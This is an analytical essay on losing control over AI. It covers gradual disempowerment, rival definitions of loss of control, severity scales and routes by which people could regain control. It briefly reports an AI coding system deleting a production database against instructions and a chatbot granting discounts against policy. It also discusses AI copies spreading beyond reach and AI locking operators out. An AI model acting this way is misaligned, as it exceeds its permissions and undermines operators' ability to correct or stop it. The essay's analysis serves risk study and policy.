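David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy and their habits have grown around it, and changing it is expensive and slow. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

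Arthur's second case follows the same pattern. Backing B costs least at the very start, when B looks worse to everyone and its only users are a few people paid to use it. After ninety people have chosen A, B's owner may have better reasons to believe in B, but backing it costs six times as much.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised people to assume they would make mistakes, and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. An electricity company that followed this advice might build ten small power stations one after another instead of a single large one, because it could stop after the third. Economists' calculations of option value support similar choices, but they require a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The town with the removable building had such a list, but Collingridge's advice was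 for people who can't make one.

Some later writers think Collingridge overstated how little people know at the early stage. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in *Collingridge's Dilemma and Technoscience* (2010) that people know something about a new technology from the beginning, because its developers have stated aims and the underlying science suggests what it might do. This is fair, though people can know what a technology is for without knowing its side effects. In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek examined online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and a small display. They argued that a technology can change the values by which people later judge it, such as what they mean by privacy. They recommend studying a technology when it first reaches a limited number of users, which is one way to get information before it becomes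 hard to change.

Control is sometimes still possible at the late stage. Governments phased out CFCs after decades of use, but they could rely on substitutes that did the same jobs, and cars have no such easy replacement. The dilemma therefore describes a common tendency, which is stronger or weaker depending on how much people have built around a technology and whether anything else can replace it.

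### Where lock-in ends and loss of control begins

Social scientists use "path dependence" in several senses. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* mentions one in which lock-in makes change "impossible or unlikely". The difference between the two matters because people may still have the power to make an unlikely change, even if they don't use it, but they have lost control if the change is impossible for them.

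Lock-in makes going back more burdensome, which mostly lowers the chance that people try, while loss of control lowers the chance that they succeed if they try. In both cases the probability of going back may be close to zero for years, so an observer who sees only that nothing changes can't tell which has happened.

Arthur uses driving on one side of the road as an example of a convention that small incentives can't change. No subsidy would have persuaded a Swedish driver to be the first to keep right. In September 1967 the Swedish government moved all traffic from the left to the right on a single day. Swedes had been locked in to driving on the left, but they had never lost control of their roads, because the government could change the rule for everyone at once.

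Whether a change can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. No single railway company could have rid Britain of its small coal wagons, but Parliament could, and eventually did. The country was locked in, while the railway company had lost control over its own traffic, if it had ever had that control. People who call a change locked in therefore assume that somebody, usually a government or a large group acting together, still has enough power to undo it.

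Lock-in could turn into loss of control if the technology people depend on also weakened their means of changing it. Typists who are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard can still earn a living, vote, go on strike and complain to the newspapers. A technology that took over their work, wrote the newspapers and staffed the police could weaken their ability to do these things.

### Gradual disempowerment

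*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this danger. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people, without any takeover. In this account, companies, governments and private citizens choose AI wherever it does a job better or more cheaply, and no machine has to want power or disobey an instruction.

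Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and states serve people, to the extent that they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which Kulveit and colleagues think is more important and easier to miss, is that these systems need people to work in them, and a system that neglects its people too badly breaks down. Nobody has seen what happens when economies and states no longer need people's work.

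#### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers as pay. People have money to spend mainly because their work is useful to somebody. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI could do nearly all thinking work, including any new jobs people might otherwise have moved to. Wages would then no longer be the main way people get money.

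Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to go along with this because they would otherwise lose business. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than a rival that did not. The change would also reinforce itself. If young people expect software to do accountancy, fewer of them train as accountants, and the shortage gives employers another reason to buy the software. This is a small example of the kind of irreversibility David described, because a country that wanted to return to human accountants would first have to train them.

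*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through investments or state payments, but they direct a shrinking share of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The paper's simplified projection, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, has wages rising at first and then collapsing before automation is complete. If that is right, wages, the most obvious warning sign, would be rising during the years when changing course was easiest, which is a severe form of Collingridge's dilemma.

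#### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on. Harmful ones can spread, but a custom that ruined the communities practising it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this limit by producing, selecting and eventually consuming much of a society's culture. An ideology could then persist even if it destroyed its human followers. AI companions and personalised propaganda might also exploit people's weaknesses faster than societies could learn to resist them.

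Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its remarks, journalists wrote about it, and this text went into the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through published text. But people published that text, so the case falls well short of a culture that no longer needs people.

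#### The state

Governments need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped push states towards schooling and political rights. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a ruler who treats the public badly enough risks revolt. If most tax came from AI companies, and machines did much of the work of officials and security forces, a government would have less to lose by ignoring the public. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws that few citizens could understand.

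The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded largely by sources such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments are often less answerable to their citizens, which gives their argument some support from real cases. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found its large oil reserves and remains one, so institutions that are already strong may hold. But every rentier state still needs people to serve in its army and police, and the scenario removes that check too.

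### Why the loss might be permanent

One reply is that these systems can correct one another. If people lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and distribute the money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path, in which wide use of AI leads to lost jobs and then to people being unable to afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to come later in that path, for instance by making sure that people's needs are met.

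Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the burden onto the state, which is under the same pressure. Citizens who used to pay for their government would now live on its payments, so it would gain leverage over them. If the state regulated what AI systems may publish in order to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what citizens hear. If voters got more direct power over the state, manipulated opinion would influence it more easily. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI could spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising.

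*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". Terrible governments in the past needed human labour and obedience, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A system that ran without people would not have that weakness. AI surveillance might anticipate rebellions. A country that refused to automate could fall behind those that did, until the strongest economies were the ones whose people had the least say. People who understood the economy and the law only through AI systems might not realise how much influence they had lost, and they would no longer have the money, organisation and understanding needed to recover it.

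Whether that makes the loss permanent depends on how complete it is. The steps about revolt and collapse hold only if machines replace nearly everyone the state and the economy depend on. If a government still needed a tenth of its people to run power stations and police forces, that tenth could bargain, though not necessarily for the benefit of the rest. Kulveit and colleagues offer no probability. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher they quote, personally estimated a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control to advanced AI and die out as a result. By Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, labour's share of American output had not changed much by the time they wrote.

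They also say that people can still intervene. Governments could require human decisions in important matters, tax AI revenue and restrict what AI systems may own. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value is lost by following a rule, the more companies and countries can gain by getting around it. Arthur's subsidy has the same weakness, because it must grow with the advantage it is meant to offset.

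### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that this decline is too smooth to be likely (*Why do we need social singularity?*, August 2026). He credits Kulveit and colleagues with bringing society into a debate that had been mostly about machines, but he objects that in their account every feedback loop makes matters worse and people mostly look on. He says that people have historically interpreted new technologies, organised around those interpretations and fought over them.

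He also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a stronger tradition of social protection than the United States, and the Chinese state controls its companies and public debate more tightly. If some societies depended much less on AI than others, disempowerment would not be global, and people elsewhere would at least have a working alternative to copy. Kulveit and colleagues' reply about competition applies here, but it is strongest in military matters, where a country that fell behind could lose its independence. A country might tolerate slower economic growth for a long time.

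Jedlička's evidence for resistance includes the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits that the direct effects were often short-lived. These episodes make it likely that people would resist, but because the machines stayed, they are weak evidence that resistance would reverse anything.

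The screenwriters' strike of 2023 is a more encouraging precedent. The Writers Guild of America won limits on how Hollywood studios could use AI, and Jedlička expects more of this, because the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. But the writers won because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike would have no such force in the condition Kulveit and colleagues describe, where nobody needs the strikers' work. The timing of resistance therefore matters as much as its size. A movement could change the course of AI if it formed while employers and governments still depended on people, but it might not if it formed twenty years later.

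Jedlička expects an early reaction because people respond to what they believe is coming. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail, for example, withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of a technological singularity provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect the development of AI. That reaction could prevent the singularity people had predicted. This would help with Collingridge's dilemma, because people would become afraid before the harm occurred. They would still have to work out which changes to make, though, and Jedlička allows that they might ignore the warnings or that the reaction could turn violent. He also expects some people to side with AI, because their jobs depend on it or because they have become attached to an AI companion.

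Societies have so far often corrected themselves and escaped technological traps, but he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by those who came through it. Past recoveries don't guarantee that people could recover from AI systems cleverer than they are, and he accepts that people could lose control permanently even while living at peace with these systems. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time until unrest broke out without warning. If the authorities suppressed it, the existing order might come out stronger, which could delay change for decades or fix a society's path for good.

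## What it means to lose control, and to what degree

Whether gradual disempowerment counts as a loss of control depends on the definition used. Official definitions differ on whether people must be unable to regain control and whether an AI system must have worked against them. The wording can have legal consequences. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report.

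### One event under several definitions

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published by an international group of experts in January 2025, defined loss of control as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems, which can do a wide variety of tasks, come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, instead defines it as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition would include a loss that lasted only an hour.

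*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a real event. A coding system wiped an entire production database, the live one a business runs on, despite instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the Code covers this, because the user could not reliably direct the system. The 2025 report's definition does not, because people regained control easily.

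Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, doubt that the drafters of the Code meant to include such a case. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One deleted database hardly meets either condition. Their argument is good because it relies on the Code's own text, but some lawmakers do want a definition that broad. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which covers the database deletion.

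Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, changed the first definition so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition now clearly includes scenarios in which recovery is possible but extremely costly, which the old wording left unclear. The database still falls outside the definition, since Bengio and colleagues distinguish their scenarios from current cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. In a footnote they also set aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they lose control without any system working against them.

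Other writers define loss of control differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published six months later, keeps the phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and includes "passively ceding control". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the safety report's new wording but counts gradual disempowerment as a form of what he calls accidental loss of control. People who quote the same sentence can therefore disagree about what it covers.

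| Does it count as a loss of control? | EU Code, read literally | Bengio and colleagues | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A coding system deletes a database, and its user stops it** | Yes | No | No | Yes, for that user and that goal |
| **An AI system locks administrators out of hospital and port software, and they remove it slowly and at great cost** | Yes | Yes | Debatable | Yes |
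| **People depend on AI until they no longer influence their economy or state** | Unclear | Set aside | Yes, if no clear path back remains | Yes |

The hospital case resembles CyberChain Reaction, a fictional scenario that Stix and colleagues use as an example. In the scenario, administrators at first have no clear way to regain control, but they eventually take the systems offline.

"Extremely costly" is vague, like "reversible", because the cost depends on who pays it. A rich country might be able to rebuild its computer networks from nothing, while a poor one might never manage it. Gruetzemacher's scheme first separates losses that are extremely costly to reverse from those that are impossible to reverse, because people need a plan for responding to the first kind but can only try to prevent the second. A loss is impossible to reverse if the probability R is zero at any cost and over any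 length of time, and extremely costly to reverse if R is high only when C is very large. He also thinks people can move a scenario from the impossible group to the costly one by preparing for it, for instance by keeping a physical means of shutting down power supplies. If he is right, the same AI system could cause a permanent loss in one country and a temporary one in another.

### What control requires

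Most of these definitions concern people's control over AI systems. Suppose an AI system obeys a dictator perfectly and helps him rule a country. The dictator controls the system, so the safety report's definition does not apply, even though the citizens can no longer decide what their country does. The definition that Chin and colleagues propose covers the citizens' loss, because it concerns people's ability to set and reach goals, whoever or whatever takes that ability away.

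Chin and colleagues divide that ability into four requirements. Heating an office building is one of their simplest examples:

1. People can set goals and change them. Somebody has to be able to choose a temperature of 20 degrees, and to choose another if the staff complain.
2. The system has a working control loop. A thermostat measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again.
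3. The system has enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings do. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues call the condition "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby.
4. The parts of the system pursue compatible goals. If one department sets the radiators to 23 degrees and another sets the air conditioning to 18, neither gets what it wants.

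People can lose control if any one of these fails. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at a power company in Ohio stopped working without the operators realising. They did not notice in time that power lines were failing, and the resulting blackout spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The operators still had the authority and the switches to act, but the control loop had failed at its first step, measurement.

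Control can also fail for lack of capacity. An editor who can assess 50 papers a month controls what her journal prints when 40 arrive. If AI tools raise submissions to 400, she can no longer tell the good papers from the fakes. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts flooded with AI-generated evidence and research journals flooded with AI-generated submissions. Their example of incompatible goals is an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy.

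People must also be willing to use the capacity they have. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, as with a powerful heater set never to run at full strength. A government may likewise have the legal power to close a data centre but never use it for fear of the economic damage. Retrieving nuclear waste from a closed repository raised the same difficulty.

The third and fourth requirements can conflict. A delivery company that dictates every detail of its drivers' work has more control over them, but leaves them less able to cope when a road closes. Giving them more discretion makes them more flexible, but also gives them more chances to work against the company's interests. The same conflict arises with an AI system, because the permissions that let it handle unexpected problems also let it do unexpected damage.

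### Losing control at one level, or for one person

People seldom have complete control or none. Chin and colleagues say that any claim about control should state who has it and at what level. A delivery company doesn't control how a driver takes each corner, but it does control whether the parcels arrive. If a storm closes the road, the company loses control of that route but may keep control of the larger goal by sending the parcels another way. Control of the larger goal can also be lost while lower-level control remains, as when a driver is in full control of the truck while the company goes bankrupt.

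The other half of the claim, who is in control, is easier to see in a story that Elkus's *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019) retells from a writer on computer security. Jessica, a teenager who is a composite of many real women, has an old laptop that she barely understands and cannot afford to upgrade. Someone compromises it so that it secretly records her through the camera, microphone and keyboard. The attacker is in control, and the companies that made her software may be meeting all their sales targets, but Jessica has lost control of her private life. Whether control has been lost therefore depends on whose control is meant.

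The four requirements also suggest when people can regain control. The delivery company recovers from the closed road because the levels above the driver still work. Its dispatch office learns of the closure, its managers can choose another route, and it has money for a train. If one fault had closed the road, cut off the dispatch office and emptied the bank account, the company could not have recovered on its own. To regain control at one level, people need either the levels used for the repair to still work or someone outside to step in, as Parliament did with Britain's coal wagons. Humanity has nobody outside it to step in, which is one reason a loss at that scale could be permanent.

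### Severity and persistence

Chin and colleagues explain how people lose control, but they don't give a scale for comparing a deleted database with the end of civilisation. Stix and colleagues compare such events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the AI system from doing more damage and by stopping what it has already set going. They compare interruption to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones up again.

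So persistence concerns Bergen's first condition, stopping, but not the second, undoing. An event can therefore score low on persistence even if people cannot reverse the harm. If an AI system wrongly switched off a hospital's ventilators for ten minutes before staff switched them back on, the event would have low persistence, but nothing could bring back the patients who died.

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees:

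- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. They put the deleted database here, and do not think it should count as loss of control at all.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as when humanity becomes extinct.

To see where the scenarios that worry researchers would fall, they reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They used that cost to place each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100:

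score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, and every ten points multiplies the cost by about thirty. A $1 million loss scores 41, and a $550 trillion loss, the highest in the set, scores 100. The border between deviation and bounded loss of control is at 62, or about $1.4 billion. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation to set the border. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods and earthquakes, so a lower border would also have been defensible. Stix and colleagues found no agreed figure for an existential catastrophe, so the upper border is only illustrative.

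Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. The bounded ones were two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a large war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. All four strict scenarios ended in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues infer from the empty category that "loss of control" doesn't refer to small events, including those already happening. This inference is weaker than their argument from the text of the Code, because people who write about the future of AI choose scenarios worth writing about, and few would describe in detail how a company loses some files. As Stix and colleagues acknowledge, the four extinctions may also be over-represented, because extinction is easier to quantify than most other outcomes. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a shorter account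 of the work, presents the three degrees as an approximate vocabulary for policymakers rather than numerically sharp categories. The degrees are useful for that purpose because a government needs different plans for a deleted database and a collapsing power grid.

Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the two scores are equal in every scenario and cannot show how severity and persistence are related. They argue that harm usually costs more when it takes longer to stop, and cite evidence that longer blackouts and recessions do more economic damage. But that evidence compares long blackouts with short ones, so it doesn't show that a costly blackout is harder to stop than a less costly event of another kind.

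Computer viruses are a counterexample. The 2025 edition of the safety report noted that viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly, and in large numbers, without causing the internet to collapse. They persist because each infected machine can infect others, but the internet keeps working because most machines resist most viruses and people can repair the rest. Cane toads are similar. They score a little under 50 for both severity and persistence if one counts only the roughly A$20 million that the Australian government spent on them. That would make them a deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain. A fairer estimate would include the damage to wildlife, but a higher total would still not show whether anyone could stop the toads.

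The 2003 blackout is the opposite case. Estimates of its cost in the United States ran from about $4 billion to $10 billion, a score of 65 to 68, but most people had electricity again within about two days. An AI system could likewise do great harm by causing a blackout and be gone within days, or it could copy itself onto thousands of computers, do little there, and be nearly impossible to remove without causing much harm.

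### A permanent loss that nobody dies of

The scale is weakest at classifying a loss of control that is permanent but doesn't kill people. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", which is understandable because their method needs a cost for every scenario. But this leaves extinction as the only outcome in their strict category, which their summary describes as "humanity as a whole becoming extinct".

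Elsewhere the border of the strict category is existential catastrophe, which could happen with everyone still alive. Permanent disempowerment would fall inside the category on this wording but outside it on the other. The cost estimate would not resolve the conflict, because people may be richer under relative disempowerment than they are today. An economist adding up the damage might then find a gain, and the scenario would have no place on the scale.

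Gruetzemacher does account for this case, noting that an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, and might instead lead to a dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity. Because he classifies events first by whether people can recover, he can put a comfortable but powerless humanity in the group for which recovery is impossible without first deciding how bad its powerlessness is. This makes his division more useful than the three degrees for deciding whether a loss is reversible, although it does not measure how bad the loss would be.

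### Whether people ever had control

All these definitions assume that people had some control to lose. Edward Lee, an engineer, denies this in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021): "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have."

He first questions who "we" are. He calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd" and points out that the engineers, investors and politicians who do make decisions are not humanity. He then argues against what he calls digital creationism, the belief that technology results from deliberate design. After forty years of writing software, he thinks that the tools, libraries and programming languages engineers inherit shape the result more than their decisions do. He also thinks that the culture into which they release a product matters at least as much to its success. In his view, engineers supply the mutations in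 an evolutionary process. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that fishermen in Brittany copied their boats from other boats. Badly made boats sank and nobody copied them, so Alain concluded that one could say the sea designed the boats.

Digital technology and its users also change each other. Facebook, for example, changes its users, who then change Facebook. Lee thinks this is why privacy laws have failed. The laws constrain companies, but people keep giving up their privacy even when the consequences are spelled out in the small print. In his view, laws can at most nudge the process, for instance through incentives, penalties and public education.

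Chin and colleagues mention Lee's objection but argue at more length with Watson and Brezovec, who made a related claim in 2025. Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but not command it, and they recommend observing how the system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. A delivery company that offers its drivers a bonus for punctuality shapes their conditions without steering their trucks, and it still gets its parcels delivered. Chin and colleagues add that people who give up the word "control" lose a way to distinguish those who can steer a system towards their goals from those who cannot.

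The same reply works against much of Lee's argument. He ends by saying that people can still nudge technology, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. On Chin and colleagues' definition, a crew that can do this reliably controls where the ship goes. Control also doesn't require design. The Breton boatbuilders wanted boats that floated, watched which ones came back, and copied those. This was a working control loop even though no builder could have explained the shape of the hull. Nor does "we" have to mean everyone, since the governments that phased out CFCs set a goal for most of the world and largely achieved it without needing 7.8 billion people to agree. Lee is right that nobody controls technology in the sense of choosing all its effects in advance, but Chin and colleagues also deny that anyone ever has absolute control.

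His objection still shows that anyone who predicts a loss of control should say how much control people have now. If voters already have little influence over their country's economy, they have less to lose to AI than some warnings imply. But they could still lose the nudges, and people who had only those would then have no way to correct a mistake.

Lee also doubts that keeping a human in charge of an automated decision helps if the machine has influenced what the human wants. A person whose wishes an AI system has shaped may still set and reach goals, and so appear to be in control. Chin and colleagues partly address this problem by counting it as a failure of goal-setting when AI leads people to replace productive goals with unproductive ones. But someone has to judge which goals are productive, and the same systems may have influenced that person too.

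## When a loss of control is permanent

People who lose all influence over a technology may regain it later. Researchers worry most about permanent losses. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a harm "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, however much it destroys, and gave the thinning of the ozone layer as an example. A "terminal" harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. For a single person, a lifetime in prison would be a terminal harm.

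A terminal harm to all of humanity is roughly what writers now call an existential catastrophe, and an existential risk is the chance of one. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth too early, or could drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing well.

Bostrom uses a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows why permanence matters. Suppose one nuclear war kills 99 per cent of all people and another kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars is bigger, because the survivors of the first could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay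 habitable for at least another billion years.

Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he includes cases where "some remote chance of recovery" remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. He also thinks that if humanity could do far better than it does now, locking in the present state of the world would be an existential catastrophe, even if it didn't look like a disaster. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's prospects.

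A permanent loss of control by all of humanity would usually meet these definitions. A smaller loss can be just as permanent without meeting them. For example, a company might never regain control of its own software while everyone else carries on as before.

### A regime with a narrow way out

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested such definitions on an imaginary case. A totalitarian government takes over the Earth, and its surveillance leaves no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades and humanity dies out. Most of the damage is done earlier, when the regime takes over.

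Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change one detail, giving people a slight chance of escape. If the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the kind of event people should try hardest to avoid. If it does count and people later escape, the loss turns out not to have been permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of possible futures, weighted by probability.

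Suppose humanity's prospects before the takeover are worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0. With a 1 per cent chance of escape, the takeover cuts humanity's prospects from 100 to 1. If the regime later removes that chance, humanity's prospects fall to 0, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call a second existential catastrophe. If people escape, their prospects return to about 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this a eucatastrophe, J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

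In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves considers whether to judge a loss by its outcome or by its prospects. On an outcome definition, a takeover is an existential catastrophe only if it actually destroys most of the future's value. Nobody living soon after it could be sure that it had, because a dictatorship that looks permanent might still fall. Greaves also gives an odder case, in which someone helps a stranger cross the road, which slightly changes who is born later, and a century afterwards one of those people sets up a permanent dictatorship. On an outcome definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. She finds this a little strange but harmless, since nobody could have foreseen it and nobody has reason to spend money preventing such acts.

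Under a prospects definition, a regime with a 1 per cent chance of ever falling is an existential catastrophe from the day it takes over, even if it later falls. Greaves prefers this kind of definition. She rejects measuring humanity's potential by the best future that remains possible, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back, so no loss would count as permanent if recovery had to be literally impossible.

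A prospects definition does not require permanence either. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, all in torment, after which the world returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as in extinction, even though the torment ends by 2200. She suggests that people who want to exclude such cases can add permanence as a separate condition. People deciding what to do about an AI system can only judge its prospects, since the outcome has not happened yet.

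### How small the chance of recovery must be

Greaves thinks either 90 or 50 per cent would be a reasonable threshold for the fraction of expected value that must be lost. If life under the regime is worth no more than extinction, and escape would restore all the lost value, a takeover passes the 90 per cent threshold when the chance of ever escaping is below 10 per cent, and the 50 per cent threshold when that chance is below 50 per cent.

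The answer changes if life under the regime is worth something. Suppose AI systems run the world, people live comfortably without any say in it, and this life is worth half as much as a future in which people were in charge. Then the loss can never exceed half the value of that future, even if there is no chance of escape. On either figure, humanity could lose control forever without an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks self-government accounts for most of the value of a human future would say this life is worth less than half, and no calculation could settle that disagreement.

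Greaves's 1 per cent is the chance that the regime *ever* falls. If the chance were instead 1 per cent every year, the probability that people were still without control after *t* years would be 0.99^t, which is 37 per cent after 100 years and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Half of all such losses would end within 69 years.

Now suppose the chance is 1 per cent in the first year but halves every year after that, to 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on. The probability that control never returns is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × …, which comes to about 98 per cent. Nearly all the hope lies in the first few years. The same starting chance can lead to very different results, as these invented cases show:

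| Yearly chance of recovery | Still lost after 100 years | Still lost after 1,000 years | Lost forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stays at 1%** | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| **Starts at 1%, halves every 20 years** | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| **Starts at 1%, halves every year** | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| **1% divided by the number of the year** | 95% | 93% | 0% |

A loss of control can be permanent only if the yearly chances of recovery shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the chance stays at 1 per cent a year, the sum grows without limit and recovery is eventually certain. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the sum is 2 per cent. With unlimited time, R, the probability of restoring a state at a given cost and within a given time, therefore reaches 100 per cent in the first case but only about 2 per cent in the second.

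The last row of the table shows why the mathematical condition is stricter than people need in practice. The chance of regaining control falls to a half of 1 per cent in the second year and a third of 1 per cent in the third. These chances also add up without limit, but so slowly that there would still be an 81 per cent chance that people had not regained control after a billion years, when the Earth might no longer be habitable.

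The threshold also depends on how early people act. If the yearly chance of recovery halves every year, a first-year chance of about 5 per cent gives people just under a 10 per cent chance of ever recovering, so the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe on the 90 per cent figure. A first-year chance of about 31 per cent would give them an even chance. Most of the benefit of better preparation would therefore come from using it immediately.

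### Four routes back

Whether the chances shrink quickly depends on what happens to the ways in which people could regain control. There are four broad routes:

1. **Operators stop the process.** They detect it, locate it and interrupt it while vital services continue.
2. **Others rebuild.** Another company, region or government sets up working systems and institutions of its own, perhaps without ever removing the AI.
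3. **The process fails by itself.** Machines wear out, power supplies stop or the system's own errors bring it down.
4. **Later generations recover.** People who weren't alive at the time learn or invent what their ancestors lacked.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki (2026) examine the operators' route in detail. They use what they call failure-mode analysis to trace how AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe and which barriers would have to fail on the way. They accept that switching off a machine is often an effective safeguard. It works if people notice the danger in time, know which machines to disconnect and can do so without creating a greater hazard.

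Stopping one machine may not stop the wider process, because copies of the system may be running in other organisations or countries, or other software may already have acted on its output. Operators may also have the legal authority and physical access to shut the system down but be unable to bear the consequences, because they have no other way to keep a hospital or a payment system working. When people have to intervene themselves, they must detect, locate and interrupt the activity, and failing at any of these steps is enough to block this way of regaining control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits are an exception, since they can halt an activity before anyone understands the problem, and some can block it before anyone has noticed.

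Each condition that could close a route leaves other ways back, except for extinction:

| Condition | Routes it can close | How control could still return |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies out of reach** | Operators stop the process | People build systems the copies cannot enter, or the copies fail |
| **Dependence that makes shutdown unbearable** | Operators stop the process | People build a substitute and then switch the system off |
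| **Lost skills and resources** | Others rebuild | Later generations relearn the skills or find other resources |
| **Active opposition** | Operators, rebuilders and later generations, while it lasts | The opposing system breaks down |
| **Extinction** | All four | None |

A loss of control is permanent only if all four routes close and stay closed. That would also be sufficient if the list of routes were complete, which nobody can guarantee. No single condition in the table is necessary, because different conditions can close the same route. For example, a loss can be permanent without copies out of reach if people depend too heavily on a single data centre to turn it off. Extinction alone is sufficient.

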